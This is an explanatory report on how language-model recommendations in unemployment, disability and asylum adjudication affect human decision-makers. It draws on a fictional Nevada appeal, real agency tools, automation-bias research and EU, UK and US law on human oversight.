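# How far AI recommendations influence human decisions in public administrative adjudication

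## What administrative adjudicators do and where language models enter

In administrative adjudication, officials in a public agency decide the case of one person or firm by applying the law to the facts in a record. They may grant or refuse a disability pension, an asylum claim, a licence or an unemployment benefit. In the United States, federal agencies alone decide millions of such cases a year, and tens of thousands of officials take part, according to the *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024), a draft from the chair's office of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. Some agencies have begun using language models to give these officials a set of relevant rules, a summary of the file, or a draft decision to sign. How far a human still decides the case, which is the usual assurance, depends on what the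 official does between receiving the output and signing, and on whether the decision would have been different without the output.

### One appeal, from denial to court

The case below is fictional. It follows Nevada's procedure, mostly as described in the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Appeals Handbook* (2018).

Elena Ortega worked the day shift in a hotel laundry in Las Vegas until her employer moved her to nights. She has a young child, and after two weeks she quit and claimed unemployment benefits.

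An adjudicator in the state employment agency reads Ortega's claim and the employer's reply. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes this first stage, drawing on work with Colorado's labour department. The adjudicator checks whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. Ortega wrote that she had asked to return to day shifts, but the employer wrote that she simply left. When accounts conflict like this, the adjudicator sends further questions to either side. The adjudicator denies the claim, the agency mails a notice, and Ortega has 11 days to appeal.

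Her appeal goes to a referee, who works for the same division that turned her down. Every state has to offer a similar stage. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*, a guide to state law, traces this duty to the Social Security Act, which requires "a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal" for people whose claims are denied. The referee swears in Ortega and her former supervisor, questions both and records the hearing. Because Ortega quit, she has to prove good cause by the greater weight of the evidence. If her employer had fired her for misconduct, it would have had to prove the misconduct. The outcome depends heavily on whether she tried to solve the problem before leaving, which the handbook lists as exhausting reasonable recourse. Ortega testifies that she never went to the personnel office but went to her supervisor twice, and she points to a text message in the file. The supervisor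 doesn't remember any such conversation.

The referee then writes and signs a decision that sets out findings of fact and conclusions of law separately. Where the evidence conflicts, she must explain why she found one side more credible. The Nevada Division of Human Resource Management's *Class Specification*, the official job description, lists these duties. She can write the decision from the file, the recording and her memory of the witnesses. She may have no transcript, because the appeals provisions in Justia's *2021 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2021) require testimony to be transcribed only if someone seeks further review.

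Nevada bought a language model to recommend decisions in unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), hearings take place on Zoom, software transcribes them, and the AI system compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. The system then recommends a decision, which the referee verifies and signs.

The draft in Ortega's case might contain a false sentence that looks ordinary, such as "The claimant conceded that she did not raise the schedule change with her employer." A referee who checks the transcript or remembers the testimony well will strike it out. Otherwise, the referee will sign a denial that rests on it.

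After that the mistake becomes much harder to correct. Ortega can appeal to the Board of Review, three people whom the governor appoints to represent labour, employers and the public. The Board considers only the evidence the referee had, unless it sends the case back for more. It may decline to review cases like this one, in which the referee upheld the original denial. Review procedures also vary by state. Connecticut's board listens to the recording of the hearing (State of Connecticut, *What does the Board of Review do with my appeal?*). West Virginia's reads a typed transcript and usually hears 5 or 10 minutes of argument from both sides combined (Legal Aid of West Virginia, *Steps in the Unemployment Compensation Procedure*).

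The district court is the last stage. Under *NRS 612.530*, as published by Public.Law, the Board's findings of fact are conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and the court rules only on questions of law. The Nevada Division of Industrial Relations defines substantial evidence as that which "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion", and the supervisor's testimony would probably meet that standard. In a real unemployment case that FindLaw reproduces, the district court ruled against a claimant named Taylor. It found that substantial evidence supported the referee's decision because Taylor had not given the referee documents showing that he did not work for a particular employer in 2019. For someone in Ortega's position, the referee may therefore be the last official who weighs the testimony.

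### How this differs from a trial

Administrative adjudication offers less time and fewer people to catch an error than a courtroom does. Magesh and colleagues point out that government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Quick Statistics* (2026) shows 13,776 first-level appeals for July 2026 alone.

Administrative adjudicators are agency staff. About 2,000 are federal administrative law judges, and many others have different titles. Nevada referees need a bachelor's degree and two years of relevant professional experience, but no law degree. They hold several hearings a day and cannot delay the schedule for a party who comes late. Most people who appear before them represent themselves, so the referees have to draw out the evidence with their own questions, which lawyers mainly do in a trial. Referees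 may also admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it.

Where the law gives the parties an evidentiary hearing, the adjudicator may decide the facts only on the evidence and argument submitted through the hearing process, plus matters of which she takes official notice. The Administrative Conference of the United States calls this the exclusive record principle. Anyone checking an AI output therefore has to check it against the case record (the forms, documents, exhibits and testimony).

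An official with this workload would understandably want a draft, but a claimant without a lawyer, and perhaps without a transcript, might never find a sentence in it that misstates what she said.

### Why a fluent account of a record can be wrong

A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing until it predicts well which piece comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. Given a hearing transcript and an instruction to draft a decision, it computes a likely continuation of that text. The transcript shapes the result heavily, so a good model's draft may well be right. But the program can generate a sentence without first matching it to a line of testimony, and a phrase that is common in such decisions ("the claimant conceded") can come out as more likely than the slightly unusual thing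 this claimant said. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* explains the term as information "not grounded in reality but presented as fact". Omissions matter just as much. When Nevada's agency tried its tool on old appeals, the drafts sometimes cited the wrong state law and the tool failed to draw on all the documents, faults that the agency's director says are now fixed. Wrong sentences read as smoothly as right ones, so a reviewer can't tell from the prose which ones to check.

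### Four levels of help

Tools differ most in how much of the decision they have already put into words when the reviewer (the official who receives the output and is responsible for the decision) first sees it. In rising order:

1. Searching rules. The tool finds statutes, guidance or past decisions, for instance the provisions on quitting after a change in working conditions. The referee still reads the record and applies the law herself.
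2. Summarising the record. The tool condenses the file or the transcript and proposes no outcome. It does select, however, and a summary of Ortega's case without the text message has lost her best piece of evidence.
3. A finding on one legal requirement. The tool proposes an answer to one of the questions on which the case depends, such as "The claimant did not exhaust reasonable recourse."
4. A recommended outcome or draft decision. The tool proposes that the referee deny benefits, usually with the findings and legal reasons already written.

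Findings on one requirement and proposals for the whole case are both recommendations. A summary is not.

A finding on a single requirement can settle a case. The test for adult disability benefits in the United States, as set out in the slides for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), has five questions. The adjudicator asks whether the person is earning above a set amount ($1,690 a month in 2026, with a higher limit for blind people), whether the impairment is severe and lasting, whether it meets or equals an official listing, whether it prevents the person from doing their past work, and whether the person could adjust to other work. A tool that dealt only with severity would address one of the five questions, but an answer of "not severe" means that the claimant is not disabled, so the claim fails.

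Real products do not always fit one level. Nevada's tool searches the law, analyses the testimony and drafts a decision, so it belongs at the top. The British Home Office's asylum tools, one for searching country policy and one for summarising interviews, belong on the two lower levels. According to a press release from the vendor Novatio Solutions, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a language model in Utah gathers information from claimants before the first decision and gives adjudicators summaries, timelines and legal points. The Colorado system that Magesh and colleagues built suggests topics and drafts questions for the parties. It proposes no outcome, so it is closest to a summary and, like a summary, steers attention towards some facts and away from others.

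The scale ranks tools by how much of the decision they formulate, not by how strongly they influence the reviewer, which has to be measured. A bad summary that nobody checks could do more damage than a draft decision that a referee checks line by line.

### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from research in aviation and healthcare, where people had long worked with automated aids. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) describe two forms of it, disregarding contradictory information and failing to search for it properly. A referee who never opens the exhibit with Ortega's text message has failed to search properly. If she has seen the message and signs the draft anyway, with no reason to discount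 the message, she has disregarded contradictory information. The research they review offers two explanations: people believe automated systems are superior, and people avoid mental effort.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc test for automation bias by asking whether decision-makers follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. This question makes sense for psychology but is too narrow for an agency. A referee who signs drafts from colleagues and machines equally carelessly would show no bias on this test, but Ortega would still lose.

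Justified trust is one of three other things that can look like automation bias to an observer. If an agency has tested a tool on cases like the present one and knows where it fails, a referee can reasonably accept its dates and citations after a light check and spend her time on the disputed conversation. Like anyone who relies on a good source, she may still be wrong now and then.

Another is anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees. It can affect even someone who checks carefully. A referee who has read "the claimant conceded" in the draft may go through the whole transcript and still take Ortega's remark about the personnel office as a concession. Having her form a view before she sees the draft might prevent this, but making her read more won't necessarily help. A colleague's opinion can anchor her in the same way.

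Finally, the referee might have denied the claim anyway, because she found the supervisor more believable. The decision would then match the recommendation without being influenced by it, so a high agreement rate alone is weak evidence of influence. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare the decisions reviewers make with and without the recommendation, and they have formal measures for this.

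### Independent judgement, signatures and time

Independent judgement means reaching a conclusion from the record and the law, even when it differs from the AI's recommendation. Adjudicators can still use the tool, and they don't have to reject a set share of its recommendations. An adjudicator who agreed with every recommendation could still be exercising independent judgement, if the recommendations were always right and she had grounds to know that.

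The official's signature shows who answers for the decision, but not whether she spent an hour with the recording or only glanced at the draft's last paragraph. Officials also signed decisions written by others before language models. According to the Nevada Division of Human Resource Management, the state's chief referee prepares a digest of the testimony for the Board of Review, advises it on the law, and writes its decisions from notes of what the Board did. Most people would probably still say the Board decides these cases, and its members act before the referee writes the decision. With an AI drafting tool like Nevada's, the draft is written before the official reaches her own conclusion, if she reaches one.

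This raises the central question of whether the tool can save much time if the checking is thorough. A headline in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* included the claim that "the time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory". Michele Evermore, a former official at the federal Department of Labor, had the same worry. In Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, she described a referee under pressure to clear a backlog who receives a recommendation and has only to "check a box".

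The trade-off may be less severe for a referee who has just conducted the hearing, because she already knows the testimony and may be able to correct a draft faster than she could write one. Nevada's agency told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review can add 10 to 30 more, while the process without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. These are the agency's estimates, and they don't specify what the referee reads during a 10-minute review. A more limited tool has had at least one careful trial, in which eight Colorado adjudicators used the question-drafting system of Magesh and colleagues on historical claims. All eight said it was useful and that they still needed to edit its drafts. It saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain.

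## Establishing what the tool gives the reviewer

The time a proper check takes depends on what the tool shows the reviewer and what it leaves out. Outsiders often struggle to determine either. For example, journalists have followed Nevada's appeals tool since mid-2024, but published accounts still conflict on whether referees were using it in 2025.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Christopher Sewell, who runs Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), traced the project to a 2023 sales call with Google, according to Gizmodo's September 2024 article *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that DETR expected approval of the contract in July 2024. The Board of Examiners (the governor, the attorney general and the secretary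 of state) approved it that August. Gizmodo valued the contract at $1 million. By March 2026, the total price was $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million, The Nevada Independent reported.

DETR chose Vertex AI, a Google cloud service for adapting existing models, rather than training its own model. Its design uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches relevant texts from a chosen database and adds them to the model's input before the model writes anything. Nevada's database holds the state's unemployment law and previous appeals. The model then writes an analysis of whether the agency should approve, deny or modify the claim.

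Retrieval gives the model better material, but mistakes remain common. Researchers from Yale and Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. According to Gizmodo's summary, the tools gave wrong or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions and incomplete answers to between 18 and 63 percent. Those products are at least two years old, and current ones are probably better.

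Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, adds that the tool summarises the case record. The referee therefore receives a summary, a recommended decision and the supporting law together. If one system has produced both the summary and the recommended decision from the same documents, an exhibit missing from the decision may well be missing from the summary too, so checking one against the other may not reveal the omission.

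The agency also expects referees to do less legal research. Carl Stanfield, its chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the tool can find provisions a referee has never seen, and that the referee then simply verifies that the law is the right one. A referee can verify a familiar provision at a glance, but for an unfamiliar one has to find out whether another provision fits the case better, which is the research Stanfield hopes to save. The award entry also recommends the tool for training new staff, but a referee who learned the law from the tool's drafts would struggle to notice when a draft cites the wrong law.

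### What 90 percent means

The contract required the tool's decisions to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers. The agency wanted the true rate to be a little higher. At 90 percent, a referee who issues 20 decisions a week would have to catch two wrong drafts a week.

The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose referees uphold the agency's original decision in 80 percent of appeals (an invented figure). A program that always recommended upholding would score 80 percent, but it would be wrong in every appeal that ought to succeed. Compared with that baseline, 90 percent is much less impressive than it sounds.

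A correct outcome can also rest on a false finding. If Elena Ortega, the fictional laundry worker, deserved to lose for some other reason, a draft that wrongly recorded her as conceding a point would still count as a success. Anchoring could also have raised the score if the state workers who did the grading read the tool's ruling before forming their own view. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether they did.

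The Nevada Independent reports no error rate for the tool since the repairs that Sewell described. In testing, the tool gave wrong citations and missed documents. Missed documents are harder for a referee to catch, because she can look up a cited provision and see that it doesn't fit, but she has to know that a document exists to notice that it's missing.

### Is it in use?

In May 2025 Stanfield described the tool to Route Fifty in the present tense and said that the appeals backlog was "pretty much caught up". Nevada DETR claimed in its award entry that the tool had cut turnaround time by up to 75 percent. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the rollout and that the agency planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". The Associated Press carried the same story on 10 March 2026 (*Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some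 lawmakers skeptical*). Sewell said that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

The March 2026 account is more believable. An agency director has little reason to invent a delay in his own project. The backlog does not support the earlier claims either, because by Sewell's figures it had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases in 2023 to under 5,000 by September 2024, when the launch was still months away. The award entry also cites the Department of Justice as having validated the agency's timeliness, although it is the Department of Labor that oversees state unemployment programmes. Perhaps the 2025 figures came from tests on old appeals and the agency described them as results.

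The human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll writes in *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion column in The Nevada Independent, that DETR has rolled out the tool. He gives no launch date or count of decisions, and most of his facts match the March report. It is therefore safest to say that the tool was about to enter live use in spring 2026. Anyone who needs to know more could ask the agency how many signed decisions began as the tool's drafts.

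Sewell has also said that when a referee disagrees with a recommendation, the referee revises the document and the agency investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could help the agency find faults in the tool, but they begin only after a referee catches something, so a wrong draft that a referee signs is not investigated. Referees may also come to see disagreement as troublesome if the agency looks for the cause in their judgment rather than in the tool. A governance committee is also supposed to monitor the system for hallucinations and bias. It was to meet weekly while the agency tuned the model and quarterly once it went live, so oversight becomes less frequent when mistakes start to affect claimants.

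### Tools that stop short of a decision

Utah's claims assistant is used earlier in the process, before the first decision. Novatio Solutions, the vendor, reports that the assistant runs on Google's Gemini, connects directly to the state's claims-filing system and went from concept to production in nine weeks. The vendor's release also quotes Patrick Frost of the Utah Department of Workforce Services, who believes the project has "the potential" to reduce follow-up calls to claimants but does not claim that it has done so.

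The Utah tool's case summaries and timelines put it on the second level. Its "legal insights" are harder to place. They could be links to statutes or remarks such as "the claimant has not shown good cause", which would be findings on a legal requirement. A few real outputs would show which they are.

Like the Colorado system that drafts questions for the parties, Utah's assistant shapes the record. It asks claimants questions and adapts them as it goes. If it never asked Ortega whether she had spoken to her supervisor, the record would not contain her answer. An adjudicator could check every line of the summary against the file, find no mistakes, and still miss the most important fact.

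The British Home Office has piloted two asylum tools, Asylum Policy Search and Asylum Case Summarisation. The search tool summarises country guidance as well as finding it, so it goes slightly beyond the first level. A mistake about country guidance could recur in every claim that raises the same question, unlike a mistake in an interview summary, which affects one claimant.

The US Social Security Administration's IMAGEN extracts medical evidence from disability files. It grew out of language-processing methods older than the models behind Nevada's tool. It searches the record, not the law, so it is best grouped with the summaries. The adjudicator still decides whether an impairment is severe, but may rely mainly on the evidence IMAGEN has extracted.

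### From the file to a finding

The public descriptions of these tools are too general to show how a particular sentence ends up on the reviewer's screen. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of the Default Assistant, which they built with judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. It deals with debt collection cases in which the person sued has not responded. Before giving judgment to the company that bought the debt, the court must check that the company's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The tool produces a finding on each of seven requirements, so it belongs on the third level.

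One requirement concerns the age of the debt. The company must have sued within four years of the last payment, its complaint must state the date of that payment, and evidence in a sworn declaration must support the date. An average case file has about 55 pages, and the relevant information may be on any of them.

The tool first turns the pages into text. Some files are scanned images, so text-recognition software works out the letters and the layout of the tables. The team chose its software after trying several options and inspecting ten representative cases. A smudged "2019" could still come out as "2018", and then every later step would use the wrong year. A reviewer who reads only the finding couldn't notice the error, but the Default Assistant links each citation to the original page, where she can see the right date. Nevada has a similar step, in which software transcribes the hearing.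 If the software drops the word "not" from an answer, a referee who doesn't remember the answer would have to check the recording.

Next, the tool splits the text by page and stores the pages in a database. This keeps most tables and headings in one piece, but it splits any table that runs over a page break, and an account number on one page may lose its connection to a payment on the next. The reviewer can catch this if she opens the cited page and reads on to the following one, though she may have no reason to.

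The tool then retrieves 4 or 10 pages for each question, depending on the requirement. A separate model converts every page and the search query into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then picks the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. The team found that this search rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases it used for development. But 10 pages are 18 percent of a 55-page file and 1 percent of a 1,000-page medical record, so the same setting could do much worse on longer files.

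A search that ranks passages by similarity in meaning can also miss relevant ones. If Ortega's message to her supervisor read "cant do nights, who gets my kid", a search for attempts to resolve a scheduling problem could easily rank it below the hotel's official policy on shift changes. The output would show the referee which pages it cites, but not a message that ranked just below the cutoff.

The only retrieval Nevada's agency has described is from the law and past appeals, so its model may receive the whole transcript at once. Its tool still missed documents in testing, so evidence can go missing there too, whatever the cause.

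Once it has the pages, the language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks out the quotes and tables it needs to answer the question. It can choose badly. For example, it might copy a date from the complaint and leave out an account statement a few pages later that contradicts that date. The reviewer would see an accurate quote and no sign of the statement.

The model might also misquote, so an ordinary matching program next searches the file for each quote, allowing for small differences, and for each table by its values. It replaces the model's version with the text in the file, or discards the quote if it finds no match. This is a strong protection against invented evidence, and an agency could reasonably insist on something like it. In Ortega's case, it should remove a line of testimony that the model had made up. It would not remove "I never went to the personnel office", which she did say,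 and which a model could cite as proof that she never told her employer about the problem. Matching establishes that the words are in the file, but not that they support the conclusion. It may also discard real evidence, such as a quote from a badly scanned page, and the published design doesn't include a way to notify the reviewer of what was discarded.

Finally, the model receives the surviving quotes and writes a finding of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. In one example from the paper, the question is whether the company stated a date of last payment. The tool answers "Satisfied", explains that the date was 4 December 2022, quotes the sentence and links to page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer gives her own answer underneath. Because the conclusion and the evidence are next to each other, she has a fair chance of noticing if the model has drawn the wrong conclusion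 from the quote.

The finding has only two possible values. This may suit debt collection, where the law students who labelled the cases could also answer "Unclear" but did so in only 11 of some 8,400 answers. It would suit an unemployment appeal much less well, because it is often unclear whether to believe someone like Ortega or her supervisor. "Not Satisfied" is also ambiguous, because the evidence may be missing from the file or the tool may have lost it during processing.

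### Errors that no single case reveals

A careful reviewer could find most of the mistakes described so far, given enough time with the file. Other mistakes are hard to recognise from any one case.

Some steps in the Default Assistant reuse the answers from earlier steps. One wrong early answer could therefore produce several wrong findings that agree with one another, and a reviewer might well take that agreement as a sign that the findings are right.

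The instructions may also contain the wrong legal test. The researchers wrote the search queries and instructions for each question by hand, following the requirements that the court applied as of September 2025. Several of the court's judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. If the court adopted one and nobody updated the instructions, the tool would apply the old rule in every case, and its output would still include real quotes and working links. A reviewer would have to know the new rule to notice the error, and would miss it if they had come to treat the tool's checklist as the law.

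Bias is even harder to see, because a reviewer cannot tell from a single finding whether the person's name affected it. The researchers tested for this by running 155 cases eight times each, varying the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. They did not test other details that might reveal a person's background, such as addresses or spending patterns.

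A tool can also repeat the mistakes in old decisions. Worledge and colleagues suspected that lack of time had affected the court's past rulings, so instead of treating them as correct answers, they had three research assistants examine each case afresh and took the majority view. Nevada's tool retrieves previous appeals, some of which presumably date from the pandemic, when agencies across the country were overwhelmed and made many mistakes. A new decision could therefore be based partly on a hurried one from 2021.

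An overall accuracy figure can also hide how often a tool makes at least one mistake in a case. Without a human reviewer, the Default Assistant was right between 87 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the requirement, and about 93 percent of the time on average. But each case has seven requirements, and their error rates add up to 51 percent. The tool would have got everything right in only 49 percent of cases if no two errors fell in the same case, and in 87 percent if the errors overlapped as much as possible. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 59 percent, so about four cases in ten would contain at least one mistake.

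### Why an omission is harder to notice

A reviewer can check a false statement more easily than she can detect an omission. If the draft says that Ortega conceded a point, she can look for the concession, and with a citation she may need to read only one page. But if a finding cites one page of a 55-page file, she would have to read the other 54 to be sure it left nothing out, and the tool was supposed to spare her that reading.

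Citations help much more with findings that something is in the file than with findings that something is absent. A single quote can prove that a complaint contains a particular date. But "The claimant did not raise the problem with her employer" is a claim about every exhibit and every minute of the hearing, so no quote can prove it. The tool can only cite examples of places where she didn't mention the problem.

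An output can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a debt buyer sues in 2024, and its complaint and a declaration both date the last payment to December 2022. An account statement on page 41 shows that the last payment was in March 2019. If the tool retrieves only the first two documents, it will accurately report what they contain and find the claim in time, although the company sued too late.

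Whom an omission harms depends partly on who has the burden of proof. A debt buyer has to prove its claim, but when the Default Assistant fails to find the evidence, it flags the requirement. Court staff can then look again, and the company can often amend its papers. Ortega has to prove that she had good cause to quit. If the tool misses her text message, the draft will include a finding that she failed to prove it, and that finding will not look unusual because many claimants do fail. Findings that a claimant has not proved something therefore need a fuller search of the record than findings that she has.

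A referee who conducted the hearing may remember enough to notice a gap in the testimony. Her memory will help less with a long exhibit that nobody discussed aloud, and a caseworker who decides from papers alone has no hearing to remember.

### Questions for the agency

Descriptions such as "AI assistant" or "human in the loop" fit every tool in this section equally well. Specific questions about the tool are usually more informative, especially if the agency can answer them with documents.

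1. What does the reviewer see, and in what order? Ask for the complete output from several real cases with the names removed. This will usually settle whether the tool summarises, makes findings or recommends an outcome.
2. Is the tool in live use? Ask for the start date and the number of signed decisions in which it played a part, and keep these apart from results on old cases.
3. Which parts of the record does the tool receive? Photographs, handwriting and recordings are the likeliest gaps. Ask whether the output lists the documents that the tool could not process.
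4. How much of the record does the model get for each question? If the tool retrieves a fixed number of pages, compare that number with the length of the longest files, not just the average one.
5. Does software check that every quote exists in the file? If so, find out whether the reviewer learns what it has discarded.
6. Does the tool search for evidence against its own finding, and can it answer "unclear"?
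7. What does the accuracy figure count? It could be outcomes, findings or whole cases without a mistake. Ask who did the grading, whether they saw the output first, and what score the tool would have got by always recommending the most common outcome.
8. How often did testing reveal missing evidence, as opposed to false statements? Somebody has to have read the full files to know.
9. Who changes the instructions when the law changes, and does the agency test the tool again afterwards? The same applies when the vendor replaces the model.
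10. What does the agency store? Matthew Dahl, a co-author of the study of legal research tools, told Gizmodo that it is difficult to reconstruct later how a model arrived at an output. The agency should at least keep the output itself, the pages that the tool retrieved, the version of the model and the reviewer's edits. Without these it can't tell whether a mistake in a signed decision came from the tool or from the official.
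11. What happens after a reviewer disagrees, and does anyone ever re-examine the cases in which she agreed?

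## Establishing what the law requires of the reviewer

EU, UK and US law differ on what officials must do with a tool's output, but most of the tests concern either authority or conduct. Authority tests require that the official had the power, training and information to reject the output, while conduct tests require that she actually considered the evidence in the case. An agency can largely meet an authority test by providing a training course and a reject button. Conduct tests require more, but a claimant can rarely prove that an official failed one.

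### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of benefits or asylum clearly has such effects, so any dispute is likely to be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

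In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the word, which would let an agency escape the rule by having someone click "approve". In their view, human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the inputs or their weights. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

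The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score mere preparation.

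The judgment depends on what usually happened after a low score, not on whether the bank's staff were free to lend anyway, as they presumably were. The test is therefore one of conduct across many cases.

It isn't clear how far the ruling extends to a public agency. The CJEU worried that SCHUFA had the information about the score but claimed not to decide, while the bank decided but lacked the information. An agency that runs its own tool makes the decision and also has the information, unless a vendor keeps the method secret. A draft decision on why Elena Ortega quit her job looks rather like a score, because it evaluates her behaviour and proposes a result. A summary would be much harder to call a decision, because it doesn't propose a result.

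"Draws strongly" also has no numerical threshold. The finding about "almost all cases" is a kind of agreement rate, which is weak evidence of influence on its own. The better reading is that a reviewer draws on a recommendation only if she uses it to reach her conclusion. But a court that has only the agreement rate might well infer that she used it this way.

If Article 22 applies, the automated decision is unlawful unless it falls under an exception. For a public agency, the realistic exception is legislation that authorises such decisions. That legislation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result. Explicit consent is another exception, but someone who needs a benefit to pay rent can hardly refuse.

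Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed by early November 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and its draft kept the word "solely". The proposal is part of a wider package. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the European Parliament had yet to adopt a position, and negotiations on a final text will follow once it does.

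### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

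Nearly all of these requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. A tool with links to the evidence and a clear way to reject a draft could arguably comply even if officials signed every draft without reading it. A regulator could reply that such oversight is not "effective" and ask for data from live use, but the article doesn't specify what data would be enough.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities assess eligibility for essential public benefits or examine asylum claims. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the outcome. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, but the vendor of a summarising tool has an obvious reason to claim it. Vendors make the assessment themselves and must document it, so an agency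 should ask for the document and check it for evidence about the tool's influence on decisions, which a statement that "a human makes the decision" doesn't provide.

These duties do not bind anyone yet, because legislators postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems on the list is 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), and Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* confirms that this covers migration and asylum. The postponement was at first only a political agreement, but the EU formally adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in service, so an agency with an older tool should check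 which date applies to it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

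This wording addresses rubber-stamping more directly than the old one did, but an agency now faces milder consequences if its human involvement is not meaningful. Most solely automated decisions are lawful as long as the agency tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Asylum claims usually concern these matters, so the Home Office would usually face the tighter restrictions if its caseworkers' involvement were not meaningful. A benefits agency that handles little sensitive data would face milder consequences, at least under data protection law.

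The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers shouldn't apply recommendations routinely and need the authority and competence to go against them. They also have to weigh and interpret each recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other relevant factors. To meet these expectations, an agency would have to show both that its reviewers have the necessary authority and that they review recommendations in this way. The guidance predates the Act and is under review by the office, so agencies should check for a newer version before relying on it.

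### The opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is the most detailed legal argument so far about language models in adjudication. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote it for the digital rights campaign group, so it is an argument for a client rather than a ruling. The client has a firm position on the tools, and The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes the group's Sara Alsherif as calling for an "immediate ban".

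It concerns the tool that summarises asylum interviews and the one that searches country policy. The central argument goes like this:

1. A caseworker has to consider all the relevant material, including the claimant's testimony and the information about her country. It isn't enough for a tool to have processed it.
2. Both tools write new text and can leave out or distort something relevant. In the pilot 9 percent of interview summaries were inaccurate, and 5 percent of the people who used the policy tool were not confident in its accuracy.
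3. The barristers know of nothing that makes caseworkers consider the originals in full. The summaries don't cite the transcript. The Home Office says caseworkers have to open the full country documents, but they could open a document without reading it.
4. The tools are there to save time, and the Home Office puts the saving at 23 minutes a case for one and 37 for the other. If caseworkers also read everything carefully, it is hard to see how they would save anything, so they probably rely on the summaries to a material extent.
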